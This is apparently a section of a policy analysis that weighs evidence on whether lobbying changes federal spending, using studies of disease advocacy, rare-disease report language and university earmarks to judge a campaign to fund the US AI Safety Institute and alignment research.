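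The dispute bears on the NIST campaign because three of the senators who signed the January 2024 letter, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, had Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity a few months earlier. The committee Cantwell chaired had permanently hired its former Horizon fellow. Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and Heinrich's said senior staff supervised theirs. Neither article shows that a fellow suggested or drafted the letter. The senators were also among the members most active on AI, which would explain both their interest in the institute and their wish for an aide who understood the subject.

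A fellow who helped with such a request would be doing the ordinary work of a congressional aide. The objection is that a private donor would be paying for it and the public might not know. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Offices could largely address the objection by naming the sponsor of any fellow who works on a bill or funding request, and the sponsor could publish its grants to organizations that stand to benefit.

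Both sides agree that the fellowships exist because Congress employs very few people with technical training. Zwetsloot said he hoped such programs would one day be unnecessary. Congress sets its own staff budgets in the Legislative Branch bill, so it could hire technical experts itself, and an office could file a request for that too.

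## Evidence on whether budget advocacy changes spending

The effect of a budget campaign can't be observed directly, because nobody can see what Congress would have done without it. For example, Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute after four senators requested the funding in a letter, but it might have done so without the letter.

Advocates usually ask for things they have some chance of getting, because a hopeless request wastes their sponsor's time. A group with a high success rate may therefore just be good at predicting what Congress will do. Groups also tend to approach members who already agree with them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a study of four policy areas that used campaign contributions as a proxy for lobbying contacts, found that conservative groups were more likely to lobby members from more conservative districts. Many of those members would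 have voted the groups' way anyway, and the study estimated that lobbying had only a modest effect on votes.

Members also hear from staff, voters, reporters and each other, so it is hard to tell whether any one piece of information changed their minds, as the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out. Events can also influence them without any lobbying. If CAISI gets much more money for FY2027, the increase will have followed the attack on Hugging Face, a change of majority and a new AI safety caucus, as well as a coalition letter.

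To separate these causes, researchers need to compare many similar programs or recipients, some with strong advocates and some without. They have found such groups in medicine and higher education.

### Advocacy for particular diseases

The sociologist Rachel Best studied federal research spending on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, she combined data on spending by NIH and a Defense Department medical program with disease charities' tax records, lists of congressional hearings where advocates testified, and death rates. Diseases with strong advocacy organizations received millions of dollars more over the period than those with weaker ones. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports her estimate that each $1,000 of lobbying was followed by $25,000 more in research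 spending on the disease the next year.

Most of this seems to have been a change in how the government divided the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) describes the contest as close to zero-sum, with the largest losses among diseases that mainly affect women, such as cervical cancer, or Black Americans, such as sickle cell anemia. Breast cancer, which had a very well-organized lobby, was an exception. But NIH's budget was growing rapidly, so a disease's funding could rise even as its share fell. The number of large disease charities grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003. These charities may have helped raise NIH's total budget, but a comparison between diseases cannot show whether they did.

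Advocacy also changed how officials judged whether a disease was getting its fair share of funding. AIDS activists won so much funding that advocates for other diseases began comparing "dollars per death", and Congress pressed NIH to match spending more closely to the number of deaths. Best found that the link between deaths and funding grew stronger over time. Stigmatized diseases such as lung and liver cancer gained much less funding than their death tolls would predict. Best also noted that pancreatic cancer patients often die too soon to campaign.

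Alignment research has no patients to testify at a hearing, so it is more like the diseases that lost out on funding, though its donors are much richer than those of most small charities. The disease campaigns also shifted NIH funding away from basic research that might have helped with many diseases. A program reserved for alignment could similarly draw NSF funding away from general machine learning research.

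### Lobbying for report language on rare diseases

*Can private money buy public science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) studies the closest parallel to an alignment campaign. It follows 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and looks for "soft earmarks", which are sentences in committee reports urging NIH to support research on a particular disease. Alignment advocates ask for the same kind of sentence.

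Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time, which removes permanent differences, such as a disease having unusually rich patients. They also adjusted for deaths, scientific publications and earlier NIH grants. When a disease's lobbyists spent more, the disease tended to get more soft earmarks the next year. After more soft earmarks, NIH tended to award more money through calls for proposals on chosen subjects. Soft earmarks were about three and a half times as strongly linked to these solicited grants as to grants for projects that researchers had proposed on their own, and the link to the researcher-proposed grants was too weak to distinguish from chance. Lobbying had no measurable effect on grants independent of soft earmarks.

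Lobbying influenced modest sums at NIH. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* estimates the overall effect at 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. According to the abstract of *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, solicited grants made up less than a third of NIH's grants.

The study does not test whether lobbying enlarged NIH's budget. Its method removes changes common to all the diseases in a given year, so if the groups had together persuaded Congress to double NIH's funding, the results would not show it. The results show only relative changes, in which funding shifts from some diseases to others or rises faster for some than for others.

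Hegde and Sampat's study also cannot rule out every other cause. In 1999 scientists found the mutations behind Rett syndrome, a brain disorder that mainly affects girls, and yearly publications on it later rose from 54 to 122. A discovery like that gives advocates a reason to lobby and Congress a reason to act even if no one lobbies. Hegde and Sampat adjusted for publications, which are an imperfect measure of scientific promise. They also found that groups lobbied more when deaths rose. This could bias a simpler comparison, but it also supports their view that lobbyists sometimes bring Congress useful information instead of distorting its choices.

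No later study seems to have directly retested these results. In *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (October 2025), Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, including Hegde, wrote that systematic evidence on how medical research money is allocated was still limited.

### Universities that lobby for themselves

*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) covers 2,382 colleges and universities from 1997 to 1999. Earmarks are useful for studying the effect of lobbying because each has a named recipient and a dollar amount. The average institution that lobbied spent about $126,000 a year on it and received $1.92 million in earmarks, or $15 for every dollar spent. But universities that lobby may be the ones with the best prospects of winning earmarks anyway, so this ratio could greatly exaggerate the effect of lobbying.

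To deal with that, they used each university's overhead rate, the percentage it adds to federal grants for running costs. A higher rate gives a university more reason to seek earmarks and more money to lobby with, but members of Congress are unlikely to know what the rate is. If universities with high rates lobby more and then win more earmarks, lobbying is a plausible cause. A research-heavy university might also have both a high overhead rate and attractive projects, though they adjusted for department rankings and medical schools. They also used each university's lobbying in the previous year, which is less convincing because relationships built one year may help win earmarks the next.

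The return on lobbying depended on whether a university's members of Congress sat on an Appropriations Committee. The average lobbying university got $11 to $17 in earmarks for each dollar it spent if it had a senator on the Senate committee, and $20 to $36 if it had a representative on the House committee. Without either, the return was indistinguishable from zero. Changes in committee membership gave some rough support for this pattern. After North Carolina lost its Senate committee seat in the 1998 election, its universities lobbied more but received half as much in earmarks. Arkansas lost its seat at the same time, but its earmarks rose.

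An extra dollar of lobbying returned much less than the average dollar. The working paper estimated that it brought in about $1.29 for a university represented by a House appropriator and $1.00 for one represented by a Senate appropriator. In the published version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) found that 10 percent more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more in earmarks with a House appropriator and 3.5 percent more with a Senate one. For a university with the average figures above, 2.8 percent would be about $54,000 in return for $12,600 of extra lobbying, or roughly $4 per extra dollar. The gap between $1 and $4 suggests how much such estimates depend on the statistical model.

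University earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. De Figueiredo and Silverman concluded that earmarks move research money from top-ranked universities to those with the right representation, but they did not test whether earmarks added to federal research spending or replaced competitive grants.

This is a good reason for alignment advocates to look for a sponsor on the Appropriations Committee. But the local advantage is probably weaker for them than for a university, because a university asks for money that will be spent in the member's own state, while competitive alignment grants could go to applicants in any state.

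### Experiments with state legislators

Randomly choosing which legislators to lobby would deal with most of these problems. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The experiments found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions on policy.

This is stronger causal evidence than the studies of diseases and universities, but it addresses a different question. A member can add a sentence to a committee report without taking a public position on it, and an advocate who supplies that sentence may be saving an aide work rather than changing anyone's mind. The result is still a reason not to assume that a well-argued briefing will win votes.

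### What CAISI's flat budget implies

CAISI received $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Over that time, the advocacy campaign grew from a letter by four senators to coalitions of two dozen organizations. The flat budget suggests that more advocacy does not reliably bring more money.

| Effect of the campaign | What one would expect to see | What the public record shows |
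|---|---|---|
| None | CAISI does about as well as similar programs without a campaign | Level funding in a year when most science agencies lost a little |
| Prevented a cut | Someone proposes less for CAISI, then members restore the money | A proposed cut of $325 million for NIST as a whole, with no public figure for CAISI |
| Produced an increase | Funding rises above the previous ceiling after a member requests it | No increase after the first $10 million |

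The three years are a weaker test than they appear because only FY2026 is informative. The institute first got money in FY2024, and the FY2025 stopgap left hardly any room for an increase. Advocates also work harder when a program is in danger, so a campaign that saved CAISI from a cut would look like a lot of effort with no result.

Other agencies offer a rough comparison for FY2026, when the administration wanted deep cuts across science. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that NASA lost $400 million, or 1.6 percent. NSF lost about 3 percent and NIST's own laboratories 1.5 percent. NIH gained $415 million, or 0.9 percent, according to Axios' *Research advocates prepare for next NIH budget fight* (2026). If the NIST coalition had made a large difference, NIST's laboratories should have done clearly better than agencies outside its letter, but they did about as well as NASA.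 Since those agencies have their own advocates, the comparison tests only what the NIST coalition added. The simplest explanation is that appropriators in both parties rejected the deep cuts for all of these agencies.

NIST's total did rise sharply, but members' local projects account for nearly all of the increase, so it says nothing about the AI campaign.

The first $10 million is the campaign's most likely success. The evidence since then is about equally consistent with the campaign having had no effect and with it having prevented a cut. There is little evidence that the campaign increased funding during that period.

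### Records that could settle it

The House's internal database of requests would show which members asked for CAISI money, how much they wanted and how they ranked it. If few members asked before 2025 and many did afterward, the campaign probably reached them. Dated drafts of the subcommittees' funding tables would be more informative, because a draft that included $10 million before the requests arrived would rule out the requests as its source.

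To tell whether advocacy prevented a cut to CAISI's budget or had no effect, a researcher would need NIST's budget proposals, the White House's replies and the Commerce Department's spending plans. These would show whether anyone wanted to give CAISI less money and, if so, when they dropped the idea. Agencies can usually withhold internal deliberations under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Act doesn't cover Congress. Interviews with committee staff might fill some gaps, though staff have reasons to exaggerate the influence of groups they work with.

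Federal lobbying reports list the bills an organization worked on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each request. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used state records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin that do show the positions interest groups took on each proposal. They note that few legislatures collect such data.

Advocates could also produce evidence themselves. In early 2027 a coalition could randomly choose half of a group of similar congressional offices, give them a briefing and a finished request, and then ask all the offices what they filed. The 29 offices in the new AI safety caucus would be an obvious group, though a sample that small would reveal only a large effect. The experiment would cost little. It would measure requests rather than money, but a campaign that cannot get offices to file requests is unlikely to change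 the final bill.

### The odds a $500,000 campaign needs

Suppose a donor could spend $500,000 either on a campaign for a $10 million federal alignment program or on direct grants to alignment researchers. The campaign breaks even if it raises the program's chance of funding by 5 percentage points, because 5 percent of $10 million is $500,000. This assumes that federal and donated dollars fund equally good research, and that the federal money would otherwise have done nothing useful.

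A campaign's value depends on how much it changes the probability of funding. If a $500,000 campaign raises the chance that Congress funds a $10 million program from 60 to 65 percent, the expected gain is $500,000 and the campaign only breaks even. Congress will probably fund the program, though, and the donor may then claim credit for the full $10 million.

In practice, the money the campaign moves to alignment research would otherwise be spent on something else. If a dollar spent that way is worth a fraction d of its value in alignment research, moving it gains only 1 − d of that value, so the break-even increase in probability is 5 percentage points divided by 1 − d.

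| Value of the displaced use, compared with alignment research | Break-even increase in probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5 points |
| Half as useful | 10 points |
| 80 percent as useful | 25 points |
| 95 percent as useful | 100 points |
| Equally useful | None is enough |

In the last row, even a campaign that was certain to succeed would only move $10 million from one good use to another, at a cost of $500,000. This applies to a request "within the amount provided" for NSF's research account, because the money would come from other research. The advocate has to believe that alignment research is much more useful than whatever NSF would drop. That may be true of a neglected field, but none of the lobbying studies can confirm it.

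If Congress instead added the money to the budget, taxpayers would pay for it. Jones and Summers's cautious estimate is a return of $4 per research dollar. With that return and a cost of $1.25 to raise each dollar in taxes, d is about 0.31 and the campaign needs 7.3 points.

Other assumptions can change the 5-point figure as much. If one success kept the program funded for three years, the figure would fall to about 1.7 points. If the agency spent only half the money on the intended research, the figure would rise to 10.

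It is hard to say whether 5 points is realistic. If extra spending on AI lobbying returned $1 to $4 per dollar, as it did for well-represented universities, a $500,000 campaign would bring in an expected $500,000 to $2 million, equivalent to raising the probability by 5 to 20 points. A campaign without a sponsor on the Appropriations Committee might achieve almost nothing. Even 20 points could be too little to justify the campaign if the request takes money from other good research.

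### Why dollars won per dollar spent misleads

Lobbyists and their critics both often calculate the return on lobbying by dividing the money a client received by the fees it paid. *The Returns to Lobbying* cites a 2006 New York Times calculation that 44 local governments received $18.41 for every dollar they paid one lobbying firm. In one Florida case, a client that paid $5,000 a month received more than $1.5 million for sewers and other public works. But the congressman involved chaired the House Appropriations Committee, so the money might have come without a lobbyist.

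Dividing the funding Congress provided by the amount advocates spent would also make the AI campaign look more effective than the evidence shows. The AI Policy Network spent $349,000 in the first nine months of 2025, and in January 2026 Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, or almost $29 for each dollar the group spent. But Congress had provided the same amount in 2024, before the group registered to lobby.

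The ratio also leaves out some costs, because lobbying reports omit things like a professor's unpaid trip to Washington or a call from a well-connected graduate. De Figueiredo and Silverman calculated that, for universities with a House appropriator, about $53,000 of additional, unreported lobbying per university would lower the return on the last dollar from $1.29 to $1.00.

Even an accurate ratio would measure the money won rather than its benefit. The ratio would be the same whether a lobbyist won $10 million for useless research or for research that prevents an accident. An earmark is income for the university that wins it, but the country is worse off if Congress took the money from a better project.

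Winning the money does not guarantee more research. NIH made 5,564 fewer grants in FY2025, a drop of 9 percent, partly because it shifted toward paying for grants up front, according to United for Medical Research figures cited by Axios. The same could happen after an alignment campaign won its $10 million, so its backers would need to count the projects started as well as the sum in the bill.
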